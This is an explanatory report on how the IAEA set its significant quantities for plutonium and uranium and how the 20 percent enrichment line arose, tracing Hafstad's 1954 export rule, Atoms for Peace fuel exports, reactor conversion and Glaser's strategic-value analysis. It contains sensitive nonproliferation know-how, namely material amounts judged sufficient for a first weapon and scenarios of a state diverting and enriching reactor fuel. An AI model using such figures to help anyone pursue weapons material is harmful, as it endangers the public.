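# The IAEA's Significant Quantities and the 20 Percent Enrichment Line as Proxies for Nuclear Danger

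## What the two numbers measure and what they stand for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and surveillance measures, called safeguards, to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn their civilian nuclear material into bombs. Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the agency works with a fixed amount for each kind of material, called the significant quantity (SQ). The SQ is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. Below that line, the SQ rises to 75 kg of uranium-235.

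Choosing figures like these takes policy judgment as well as physics. In its booklet *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, the IAEA (1983) conceded that its detection goals, the SQ among them, "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms".

### Uranium, plutonium and enrichment

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238. When a slow neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain such a reaction, and it varies with the material and the circumstances.

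Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in uranium and the industrial process that raises it. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically, so separating them is difficult and expensive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), this is the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more.

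Plutonium can also be used in weapons. It occurs in nature only in traces, so people make it in reactors, where uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. A reactor burning ordinary uranium fuel therefore produces plutonium whether or not its operator wants any. The plutonium sits in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive fission products, and a state that wants to use it must first extract it in a reprocessing plant. Separating plutonium from uranium is chemically easier than enriching uranium, because the two are different elements, but the radioactivity requires heavy shielding and remote handling. Irradiating thorium in a similar way yields uranium-233, a third weapon-usable material, which this report discusses only briefly.

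### What a state accepts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document of June 1972 reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Agreements based on it are called comprehensive because they cover all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or anywhere else under its control. Before the treaty, agreements covered only specified material, facilities and equipment, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*.

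The state must run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the results with its own measurements. The state must also give the IAEA information about the material and the design of the facilities that hold it, although the agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. Finally, it must let inspectors do their work. The state can object to a particular inspector, but if it keeps refusing, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

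The IAEA must also avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development or interfering unduly in the running of plants. Safeguards procedures do not cover mining and ore processing. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the agency. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have only voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, including those five.

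The SQ is based on paragraph 28 of the template, which makes the aim of safeguards the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". Diversion means moving nuclear material out of peaceful use and into explosives or unknown purposes. Safeguards are also meant to deter states from trying this by creating a risk of early discovery. The paragraph gives no figure for a significant quantity and does not define "timely", so the IAEA had to do both.

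### The significant quantity

The IAEA lists the current figures in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a reference work without legal status. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of a material at which making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It adds that significant quantities allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing and "should not be confused with critical masses".

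"Cannot be excluded" is a cautious standard. It marks the amount at which the IAEA is no longer willing to rule out a weapon, and it leaves open whether a given state could build one. Because the SQ allows for losses, it refers to the amount a state would have to divert, which is more than would end up in a device. This is also one reason for the warning about critical masses. The IAEA noted in its 1983 booklet that the minimum critical mass is smaller than the amounts it had adopted.

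In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), George Moore objects to two common descriptions of the SQ, as the approximate amount needed for a single Nagasaki-type bomb and as the minimum amount needed for any bomb. He is plainly right about the minimum, given the definition. The other description is harder to dismiss. In *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (1999), Thomas Shea, then a senior IAEA official, wrote that 8 kg of plutonium was considered adequate for a state's first nuclear weapon, allowing for process losses and the cautious design of a state that has never run a nuclear test. That comes close to calling the SQ enough for roughly one bomb, provided the bomb is the first one built by a state without test experience.

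The Glossary gives these values:

| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 (low-enriched, natural and depleted) | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
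| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The table in Moore's article misprints the isotope in the 25 kg and 75 kg entries as uranium-233, where the IAEA's original has uranium-235.

The middle column divides the materials by what a state would still have to do to them. Direct-use material can go into an explosive without further enrichment or transmutation, the change of one element into another that happens in a reactor. Indirect-use material needs one or the other first. Plutonium in spent fuel counts as direct-use because it is already plutonium, even though extracting it takes time and effort. Low-enriched uranium counts as indirect-use at every level up to the 20 percent line. The IAEA inspects it anyway because, as Shea explains, monitoring the materials used to make weapon material gives the agency more chances to notice a state working toward a weapon.

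In 1983 the IAEA said that the 25 kg was an estimate for uranium containing more than 90 to 95 percent uranium-235, and that it had set the SQ for all highly enriched uranium to the same weight. A kilogram of uranium-235 therefore counts the same in uranium enriched to 20 percent as in weapons-grade uranium.

### Uranium on either side of 20 percent

Uranium SQs refer to the uranium-235 inside the material. To find out how much uranium makes up one SQ, one divides by the enrichment:

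| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in one SQ | Total uranium in one SQ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 75 kg | 1,500 kg |
| 10 percent | 75 kg | 750 kg |
| 19.75 percent | 75 kg | about 380 kg |
| 20 percent | 25 kg | 125 kg |

Between 5 and 19.75 percent, the total falls smoothly because richer uranium holds more uranium-235 per kilogram, so less of it is needed to reach 75 kg. Between 19.75 and 20 percent, the total drops to a third, although the material barely changes, with each kilogram of uranium gaining 2.5 grams of uranium-235.

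A store of 300 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent contains 59.25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 0.8 of an SQ. At 20 percent, the same amount of uranium contains 60 kg of uranium-235, which is 2.4 SQs. The number of SQs roughly triples, although the amount of uranium-235 differs by only 750 grams.

A rule about enrichment does not seem to need an abrupt change at any particular level, because the IAEA's own documents include two other measures of uranium that have none.

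For plutonium, the effective kilogram is the weight in kilograms. For uranium at 1 percent enrichment or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the value rises steeply with enrichment but does not jump at 20 percent. For example, 300 kg of uranium comes to 11.7 effective kilograms at 19.75 percent and 12 at 20 percent. The IAEA has used the unit for administrative purposes. Its safeguards system of the 1960s (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) used it to set the maximum number of routine inspections at a reactor, from none at up to 1 effective kilogram to a right of access at all times above 60. In the INFCIRC/153 template for safeguards agreements, the unit helps determine whether a place that uses nuclear material counts as a facility.

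The other measure governs exemptions. Under paragraph 37 of the IAEA template, a state may ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium at 20 percent or above counts toward that total as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium below 20 percent as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. The 20 percent line does appear here, but the drafters chose the factor of five so that the two formulas give the same result at 20 percent. If a state uses the whole allowance for uranium, it can exempt 5 kg at 20 percent, about 5.1 kg at 19.75 percent or 80 kg at 5 percent.

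One SQ of uranium at 19.75 percent comes to 14.8 effective kilograms, and one SQ at 20 percent to only 5, so the effective kilogram ranks the SQ of less enriched uranium higher. The IAEA did not design the effective kilogram to express how close a material is to a weapon, so this ranking does not make it a truer measure of danger. But the comparison does show that the jump in the SQs at 20 percent results from a choice to sort uranium into two categories and give each its own quantity. The same 75 kg therefore applies to uranium at 19.75 percent and to ordinary reactor fuel.

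### The SQ as a hazard proxy

An inspector can weigh material and measure its isotopes, but no instrument can measure how dangerous a stock of uranium is. The SQ therefore serves as a hazard proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a direct judgment of how dangerous something is. Discussions of the SQ tend to conflate four things, and separating them helps show what such a proxy can do.

The IAEA fears that a government will build a nuclear explosive from material it had pledged to peaceful use, and in particular, as Shea describes it, that a state will acquire its first weapon.

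Feasibility is a separate judgment that depends on who is making the attempt and what they start with. It requires an adversary assumption, meaning the skill, resources and aims attributed to the other party. The IAEA assumes a state that can draw on all its resources but has never tested a weapon. Its Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it developed between 1988 and 1995, are based on the premise that the ability to turn diverted material into weapon form cannot be ruled out for any state, whatever is known about that state.

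The amount of material considered significant depends on the assumed adversary. The IAEA observed in 1983 that a national system guarding against thieves and terrorists may have to treat a relatively small amount of plutonium as significant because of its toxicity alone. According to Moore, the United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary.

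The number, whether 8, 25 or 75 kg, comes after this judgment and reduces it to a rule that an accountant can apply, which leaves out much of the judgment. The SQ is the same for every country, although the political significance of a missing SQ varies. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA remarked that a single missing SQ could have considerable repercussions in one non-nuclear state and much less significance in another, and that it would hardly matter at all in a state that already had nuclear weapons.

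The IAEA uses the SQ to set its inspection goals, which define what inspectors must do at a plant before they can conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more. A state does not trigger a response merely by acquiring an SQ, and plenty of states lawfully hold many.

These four can fail separately, so it helps to keep them apart. If someone shows that an experienced weapons laboratory could build a weapon with less than 8 kg of plutonium, they have changed the adversary. They would still have to show that a beginner could do the same before concluding that the IAEA had misjudged the case it meant to cover. Someone else may accept the 8 kg but argue that inspectors visit too seldom to catch its removal. That complaint concerns the action, and a smaller SQ is only one possible remedy.

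Nuclear material suits a numerical proxy better than most dangerous things do because it can be measured. The IAEA explained in 1983 that inspectors can detect and measure it far more easily than conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria, and that in the early years it was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. But measuring enrichment to a fraction of a percent does not show where the danger changes. The harm feared is the same at 19.75 percent as at 20 percent, and the measurements are almost the same, so the threefold step in the significant quantity rests entirely on a judgment of feasibility, namely that a state must enrich uranium further before it can make a weapon only if the uranium is below 20 percent.

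## How uranium came to be divided at 20 percent

The IAEA adopted the 20 percent line from American officials, who had drawn it in the mid-1950s when deciding which reactor fuel the United States could send abroad. An *Editor's Note* (2006) in *Science & Global Security* described the figure's origins as "somewhat obscure". Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016) traced it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Hafstad treated 20 percent as the top of a range that he thought acceptable only in small amounts, not as the point where uranium becomes usable in a weapon.

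### Fuel for Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the leading nuclear governments contribute some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency for peaceful use. The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, was a sharp change from the policy of the Truman administration, which had tried to preserve the American monopoly on atomic weapons for as long as possible.

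Brown and Glaser find several motives behind Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The administration wanted to ease public fear of nuclear technology at home and to show a peaceful side of its nuclear policy abroad. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could give away enriched uranium without hampering its own weapons programme, while equal donations might hold back the Soviet Union, which had less to spare. American industry stood to gain too, because a country that wanted nuclear power would probably begin with a research reactor (a small reactor for experiments and training), and the firm that supplied it could hope to sell power reactors later.

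Soviet officials objected that more reactors would mean more material for weapons. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov raised this objection with the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, in Geneva in May 1954.

In August 1954 the National Security Council issued a directive on the programme, recommending that the United States support the construction of research reactors abroad and supply their fuel, provided the fuel was "of less than weapons grade". But Hafstad pointed out in his memorandum that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapon quality. American officials understood that the 93 percent enriched fuel used at home would not be available for export. Hafstad had to find a lower enrichment that the government could defend as safe and that foreign customers would still want.

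### Hafstad's two-part rule

Hafstad had information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, that uranium enriched to 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon". He had no equally clear figure for the enrichment at which uranium became suitable, and wrote that "no definite upper limit can be set". He reasoned that above 10 percent the government could still prevent a weapon by restricting how much uranium it issued.

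He therefore recommended that the government regard uranium enriched to 10 percent or less as not of weapons quality in any amount. Between 10 and 20 percent, it should regard the uranium as not of weapons significance as long as each country's total stayed below a cap. The cap shrank as the enrichment rose, and at 20 percent it was about 31 kg of uranium, which contains 6.2 kg of uranium-235.

According to Brown and Glaser's reconstruction, the cap was meant to prevent any foreign country from receiving enough material for even one low-yield weapon. Hafstad admitted that a country holding the full permitted amount might in theory manage to make one, but he thought this "would require the utmost ingenuity" and was willing to discount that possibility. The cap applied to the whole country because he was not willing to assume that a government would leave its fuel scattered among separate reactors.

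The IAEA's significant quantity for uranium at 19.75 percent is about 380 kg, roughly twelve times Hafstad's cap on the same material. The numbers differ partly because Hafstad was limiting what a country could receive, while the IAEA was setting a target for what inspectors should be able to detect. The IAEA's indirect-use category also assumes that a state would enrich the uranium further, whereas Hafstad worried about a state using it as delivered. Brown and Glaser remark that his analysis is "not entirely consistent" with the IAEA's later definition.

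### Why exports went up to 20 percent

Hafstad set the export limit above 10 percent enrichment because of how low enrichment affects research reactors, although a 10 percent limit would have been the simplest rule if uranium at that level was safe in any quantity.

A reactor designer wants a certain amount of uranium-235 in a small core, because a compact core gives experimenters a more intense supply of neutrons. At lower enrichment, the same amount of uranium-235 comes with more uranium-238, which takes up space and absorbs neutrons. Hafstad estimated that a reactor running on 20 percent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the American reactors used. He expected no "large sacrifice in cost or usefulness".

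*On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser 2006) illustrates the problem of space by comparing fuels with the same concentration of uranium-235 as a modern fuel containing 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre at 19.75 percent enrichment. At 93 percent, about 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre is enough, which was typical of research reactor fuel until the late 1970s. At 10 percent, the fuel would need about 9.5 grams, and at 5 percent about 19 grams, the density of solid uranium metal. The reactors that Hafstad had in mind were mostly less demanding, but the comparison shows why every reduction in enrichment is harder than the last, since halving the enrichment doubles the uranium that has to fit into the same volume.

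Brown and Glaser infer that Hafstad chose 20 percent to limit the effect on performance and cost, and that the limit on quantity was meant to offset the extra risk. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the AEC allowed exports up to 20 percent partly out of concern about the higher cost of reactors using less enriched fuel. Hafstad's own remarks about cost and usefulness support the inference. It means that the 20 percent figure began as a commercial compromise, defensible on security grounds only together with the limit on quantity.

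### How the cap disappeared

Hafstad's rule depended on his assumption that most customers would want very low-power reactors or experimental assemblies that produced almost no power. He thought the AEC could probably supply most of the material enriched to 10 percent or less if necessary. He proposed an initial allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20 percent or less, which he thought would support "three to perhaps fifty" reactors.

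Even the lower end of that range was hard to reconcile with the cap. If only three reactors shared the 100 kg, each would get about 33 kg of uranium-235, more than five times what one country could hold at 20 percent. Reactors of that size could have met the rule only by using uranium enriched to 10 percent or less.

Customers preferred uranium enriched to 20 percent. In August 1955 the American physicist Alvin Weinberg announced at the first Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva that the United States had tested sample fuel elements at that enrichment for foreign use. American firms later sold several reactors modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, which ran on weapon-grade uranium at 30 megawatts. The early export versions typically ran at 5 megawatts, and their cores held 20 to 30 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment. One such core used up most or all of a country's allowance,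 leaving little or none for replacement fuel or spent fuel in storage. West Germany had two reactors of this type by 1958.

In 1958 the government abandoned the 20 percent limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium, though it could have enforced the cap, raised it, or insisted on 10 percent fuel for larger reactors. The cap was incompatible with the new policy because, as Brown and Glaser note, applying it to weapon-grade fuel would have left each country with too little to run any research reactor in the megawatt range.

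Highly enriched uranium (HEU) quickly became the standard fuel for American-supplied research reactors, and most existing ones switched to it. Exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone and totaled almost 18 tonnes by 1978. In the IAEA's present units, 18 tonnes would be 144 significant quantities if it were all enriched to 20 percent, the minimum for HEU, and about 670 if it were all enriched to 93 percent. *Neutronics Calculations Relevant to the Conversion of Research Reactors to Low-Enriched Fuel* (Glaser, 2005) reports that almost 50 countries received HEU for research reactors.

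The United States drew the 20 percent line that many people now regard as a basic fact about uranium. It kept the line as an export limit for about four years, then ignored it for the next twenty years.

### The return to 20 percent

American attitudes changed in the 1970s, especially after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. In 1978 the United States set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme to develop low-enriched fuels so that civilian research reactors could stop using HEU. The programme again set the limit at 20 percent. According to Brown and Glaser, its founders did not consider restoring Hafstad's restriction on quantity.

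The 20 percent figure gained much stronger backing from the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, an IAEA-led study of the proliferation risks of civilian nuclear technology that ran from 1978 to 1980. One of its working groups recommended reducing the enrichment of research reactor fuel, preferably to 20 percent or less, a level it described as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to the use of the uranium in weapons. The United States had preferred 10 percent as recently as 1977, so this recognition was newer and less settled than the working group implied. According to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Moore quotes, the IAEA published its first safeguards glossary in the same year as the working group's report and classed uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as direct-use material.

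Hafstad had thought uranium between 10 and 20 percent tolerable if no country had much of it. The working group went well beyond this, calling low enrichment a sufficient barrier without any condition on quantity. This made sense for the decision it faced, because research reactors then ran on weapon-grade fuel and almost any fuel below 20 percent would have been a great improvement. The statement is weaker support for the idea that a country can safely hold unlimited amounts of uranium at 19.75 percent.

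Conversion still depended on reactor performance. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) quotes the agreed criteria for a feasible conversion. Safety margins and fuel reliability had to be at least as good as with HEU, and any loss of performance or rise in operating costs could be no more than marginal. Hafstad had set similar conditions for the original exports, but engineers now had to meet them in reactors already adapted to weapon-grade fuel.

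Converting reactors to 20 percent fuel relied mainly on packing more uranium into each cubic centimetre of fuel. The participants in the fuel cycle evaluation estimated that 90 percent or more of all research reactors could eventually convert if such fuels succeeded. They also warned that stopping at an intermediate enrichment on the way to 20 percent might increase the total effort. An article in Nuclear Engineering International later complained that fuel with 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, the density behind this estimate, had been qualified since 1983, yet far fewer than 90 percent of reactors had converted. Evidently, technical feasibility alone was not enough to make operators switch.

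By July 2020, 71 reactors in nearly 40 countries had nevertheless switched to low-enriched fuel and another 31 had shut down permanently, according to *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* (Nunez, 2020). Nigeria's only operating research reactor, the last in Africa to use HEU, converted in late 2018.

How governments measure this progress also reflects the loss of the cap. Officials consider a country cleared of HEU once it holds less than one kilogram of it. They do not count the uranium that replaces it, enriched to just below 20 percent, however much the country holds.

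### A separate rule for American facilities

The exports involved foreign governments. Inside the United States, regulators had to decide how carefully private companies and universities should guard their uranium, mainly against theft. They arrived at the same 20 percent line in a different way, which is harder to trace because part of the record is still secret.

Kemp and colleagues report that the AEC organised a new study in the mid-1960s to give its domestic accounting and security requirements a technical basis. The resulting *Study of Strategic Importance of Nuclear Materials* is dated 5 December 1966. The security rules the AEC eventually developed from this work exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable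 uranium in its rule on physical protection (guards, barriers and alarms).

This looks like a retreat from 1954, when Hafstad had declared uranium safe in any amount only up to 10 percent. Kemp and colleagues say the reasons are unclear because the details are still classified, but they suggest several. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent was rare and went mostly to research reactors, each of which held too little for a practical weapon. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would steal from several reactors at once. The AEC had also taken its view of safeguards from a panel of industry representatives who expected plutonium to fuel future reactors. Plutonium is a much more attractive bomb material, so anyone preparing for its widespread use might reasonably have given little thought to small amounts of 20 percent uranium.

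If this explanation is right, the exemption depended on who the adversary was. A government can collect the fuel from all the reactors on its territory, which is why Hafstad counted the uranium country by country. Thieves would have to break into each building separately, so a regulator could look at one reactor at a time and find that none held enough to matter. But the resulting rule mentioned only enrichment and did not limit how much uranium a single site could hold, so it would still apply if the amounts grew.

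That effect persists in the categories that determine how strictly facilities must protect nuclear material. Protection for Category I, the highest, must be designed to prevent theft, while protection for Category II aims to detect it early. Under both American and international schemes, uranium below 20 percent never reaches Category I, "no matter how large a quantity is present", as *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* puts it. High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is now the name for roughly the range that Hafstad wanted to cap.

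The domestic rules also changed slowly. Harris and Rivers (2016), of the NRC staff, wrote in *Rulemaking Activities for Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material* that the commission had last updated its physical protection regulations more than 30 years earlier. It was then working on a revision that would account for changed threats and how attractive different materials were to an adversary.

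### Glaser's case for fuel just under 20 percent

Governments had been using the 20 percent line for decades before anyone carefully examined whether it was a good choice. In a conference paper, *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion: Why 20%?*, Glaser (2005) asked which enrichment would give a state the least useful material over the normal life of a research reactor, not what Hafstad had intended. He published the full analysis in 2006.

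Reactor fuel can give a state two materials for weapons, uranium and plutonium. Lowering the enrichment makes the uranium less useful for weapons, but the fuel then contains more uranium-238 and so breeds more plutonium. The least dangerous enrichment is therefore not simply the lowest possible, but should be a level between natural and weapon-grade uranium at which neither material is very useful.

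To find it, Glaser modelled a typical 30-megawatt materials testing reactor running 300 days a year. He simulated fuels from 5 to 93 percent enrichment, keeping the concentration of uranium-235 the same so that the reactor could do comparable work. For each fuel, he calculated how much fresh uranium the reactor would need in a year and how much plutonium its spent fuel would contain, assuming that operators removed the fuel after it had used up 40 percent of its uranium-235. The first three columns below give some of his results. The last column converts them into the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs), counting the fresh uranium and the plutonium but not the uranium left in the spent fuel.

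| Enrichment of the fuel | Fresh uranium per year | Plutonium in spent fuel per year | Total in SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 463 kg | 3.02 kg | 0.69 |
| 10 percent | 255 kg | 1.80 kg | 0.56 |
| 19.75 percent | 136 kg | 1.07 kg | 0.49 |
| 30 percent | 91 kg | 0.77 kg | 1.19 |
| 45 percent | 62 kg | 0.52 kg | 1.17 |
| 93 percent | 31 kg | 0.08 kg | 1.15 |

The total in SQs is lowest at 19.75 percent, but this is not independent evidence for the 20 percent line, because the jump between 19.75 and 30 percent comes entirely from the threefold step in the IAEA's own values. The comparison is more informative below 20 percent, where the amount of uranium-235 hardly changes and the total falls as enrichment rises because the fuel breeds less plutonium.

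Glaser used a measure without such a step. He expressed the uranium and the plutonium as shares of the amounts a state would need for an explosive, and gradually reduced the value of the uranium as its enrichment fell. He called the sum of the two the strategic value of the fuel. He acknowledged that the approach was highly simplified and that some of its assumptions were unavoidably ad hoc. Because the result depends on what a state can do with each material, he repeated the calculation for three kinds of state.

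A state with only basic capabilities could build a crude device from uranium but could not use the plutonium. For such a state, the value of the fuel falls by about three quarters as enrichment drops from 93 to 45 percent, and it is close to zero at 20 percent and below. Since plutonium is not a concern in this case, there is no reason not to reduce enrichment below 20 percent.

Glaser also considered a more advanced state that could use both uranium and plutonium but could not enrich the uranium. For that state, the fuel's strategic value was lowest between 15 and 20 percent enrichment. At 19.75 percent, it was nearly 90 percent below that of weapon-grade fuel. At lower enrichments, the plutonium began to account for most of the strategic value, and the total rose again. Of Glaser's results, this one best fits the established 20 percent limit.

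The third state had the same abilities and a small enrichment plant. A historical example is Iraq, which planned in its crash programme at the start of the 1990s to divert safeguarded 80 percent research reactor fuel and enrich it further. For such a state, the best enrichment depends on the size of the plant. With the smallest capacity Glaser considered, the value was lowest at 30 percent, and 19.75 percent was almost as low. With twice that capacity the minimum was at 19.75 percent, and with larger plants it moved down to 10 percent. A state with much more capacity would not need to divert research reactor fuel, because it could start from undeclared natural uranium.

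Glaser concluded that the 20 percent limit was a reasonable and even optimal choice for converting research reactors. He described the position of the plutonium minimum as a coincidence. This fits the history, since Hafstad's rule applied to the uranium a country received and set no limit on the plutonium its reactors would breed. The *Editor's Note* introducing the article accepted the conclusion but added that the best enrichment depends to some degree on the scenario.

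Glaser's results strengthen the case against going above 20 percent. When he wrote, the designers of some new reactors were using or considering fuel above that limit. The German FRM-II, near Munich, had started up in 2004 with 93 percent fuel, and its operators planned to switch to fuel of at most 50 percent by the end of 2010. French designers were considering 30 to 35 percent for the Jules Horowitz reactor as a fallback. Glaser found no technical argument for relaxing the limit. In his calculations, fuel well above 20 percent gave a state more in nearly every scenario, and the exception at 30 percent was very small.

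### What would move the line

People have justified the 20 percent line on grounds of weapon feasibility, as a commercial compromise, and as the level with the lowest overall risk for research reactors. New evidence would affect each justification differently.

If the 20 percent line is meant to mark what is feasible, it should follow the best knowledge of what a state can turn into a weapon. Los Alamos supplied a level, 10 percent, that Hafstad could call safe in any amount, but it did not identify a definite point at which the danger began. The fuel cycle evaluation treated 20 percent as a sufficient barrier. Glaser similarly concluded in 2006 that enrichment below 20 percent practically ruled out using the fuel directly in an explosive. Kemp and colleagues now place the practical limit lower, so the range between 10 and 20 percent is disputed.

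The 20 percent line was a commercial compromise that depended on the fuel technology of the 1950s. At that time, it would have been difficult to make fuel for a powerful research reactor that held enough uranium-235 at 10 percent enrichment. In his thesis, Glaser reports that uranium-molybdenum alloys with up to 16 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre had performed very well under irradiation in 2002, and his model needs only 9.5 grams at 10 percent. The original reason for going above 10 percent has therefore become weaker, although such a fuel would still contain more neutron-absorbing uranium-238 and developers would have to prove it in real reactors.

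Lowering the fuel's enrichment further below 20 percent might not minimize overall risk. In Glaser's model, going from 19.75 to 10 percent raises the plutonium produced each year from 1.07 to 1.80 kg. A state able to extract and use plutonium would gain from this change, even though the uranium would be less useful. The change would hardly matter for a state limited to crude uranium devices, because the fuel already has almost no value for them at 20 percent.

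This last justification is also the narrowest. Glaser found that 20 percent suits research reactors, and his reactor needs about 136 kg of uranium a year at 19.75 percent. Kemp and colleagues describe planned power reactors whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms at similar enrichments. Glaser's finding does not establish what enrichment is safe in those quantities. Hafstad's memorandum included a rule that would have limited them, but the United States dropped that part in 1958.

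## How 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 were chosen

The 8 kg and 25 kg figures have a separate history from the 20 percent line. A 1967 United Nations report on the effects and costs of nuclear weapons gave both figures, ten years before the IAEA put numbers on its significant quantities (SQs). The IAEA later cited that report as its source, but the report does not show how the figures were calculated.

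### The cost estimate of 1967

In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, to report on the effects of nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a country's security and economy. He appointed twelve experts from twelve countries, including Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser; Vikram Sarabhai, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission; and Martin Fehrm, head of Sweden's defence research institute. The group delivered a unanimous report in October 1967, and the United Nations published it as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

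To estimate the cost of a warhead about as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the experts assumed that it would contain about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium (enriched to between 90 and 95 percent) or about 8 kg of plutonium that was 95 percent plutonium-239. For both figures, the annex cites a Swedish study that was carried out for the report and also supplied many of its cost estimates. The annex does not explain how the Swedish researchers arrived at the figures. The experts noted that military secrecy severely limited published information about assembling warheads.

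The experts did not need a precise figure for the plutonium in a warhead. They estimated that making ten plutonium warheads a year for ten years would cost $188 million, including $151 million for the plutonium. Bombers and missiles brought the cost of even a modest nuclear force to at least $1,700 million. If a warhead had needed a quarter less plutonium than they assumed, the cost of the force would have fallen by little more than 2 percent. They would still have concluded that only about seven more countries could afford one without diverting a major part of their technical resources. An error of that size matters much more to an inspectorate, which uses the figure to decide how small a loss it should be able to detect.

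The IAEA also applies the figures more widely than the experts did. Their 25 kg was the total weight of weapons-grade uranium, of which 22.5 to 24 kg was uranium-235, and they gave no estimate for uranium enriched to 20 or 50 percent. Their 8 kg was for almost pure plutonium-239, but the IAEA uses it for nearly all plutonium, including what builds up in power reactor fuel.

They did not give a weight for uranium-233, which they left out of their costings because it was still rare, so the IAEA's 8 kg figure for it must have come from somewhere else.

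### Threshold amounts and significant quantities

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, quote the passage in which the IAEA cited the 1967 report. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted the IAEA to lower its figures. There the IAEA called the 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233 and 25 kg of uranium-235 "threshold amounts" and defined the term as "the approximate quantity of special fissionable material required for a single nuclear device". Special fissionable material is the IAEA statute's term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

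A threshold amount is an estimate of how much material it takes to make one device. An SQ is the amount at which the IAEA is no longer willing to rule out that a state could make one. Setting an SQ from that estimate requires deciding how cautious the agency should be. For example, an agency could accept that a device takes 8 kg of plutonium but look for losses of 4 kg, because a state might take material from two plants. It could also settle for finding larger losses if its instruments were poor. For direct-use material, the IAEA made the SQ equal to the threshold amount.

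Indirect-use materials also have SQs, but Cochran and Paine list threshold amounts only for direct-use material. The SQ definition when they wrote included the words "taking into account any conversion process involved", which could cover the enrichment or irradiation a state would still have to carry out before using indirect-use material in a weapon.

The distinction also helps with Moore's objection to describing the SQ as enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. That description fits the threshold amount well, because the UN experts based their estimate on a warhead of about that power.

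### The state that the figures assume

The UN experts considered much the same case as the IAEA later did, a state making its first nuclear weapon. They estimated the cost of a "first generation of simple nuclear warheads" for countries that already had the necessary scientists and industry, and warned that less developed countries would pay considerably more.

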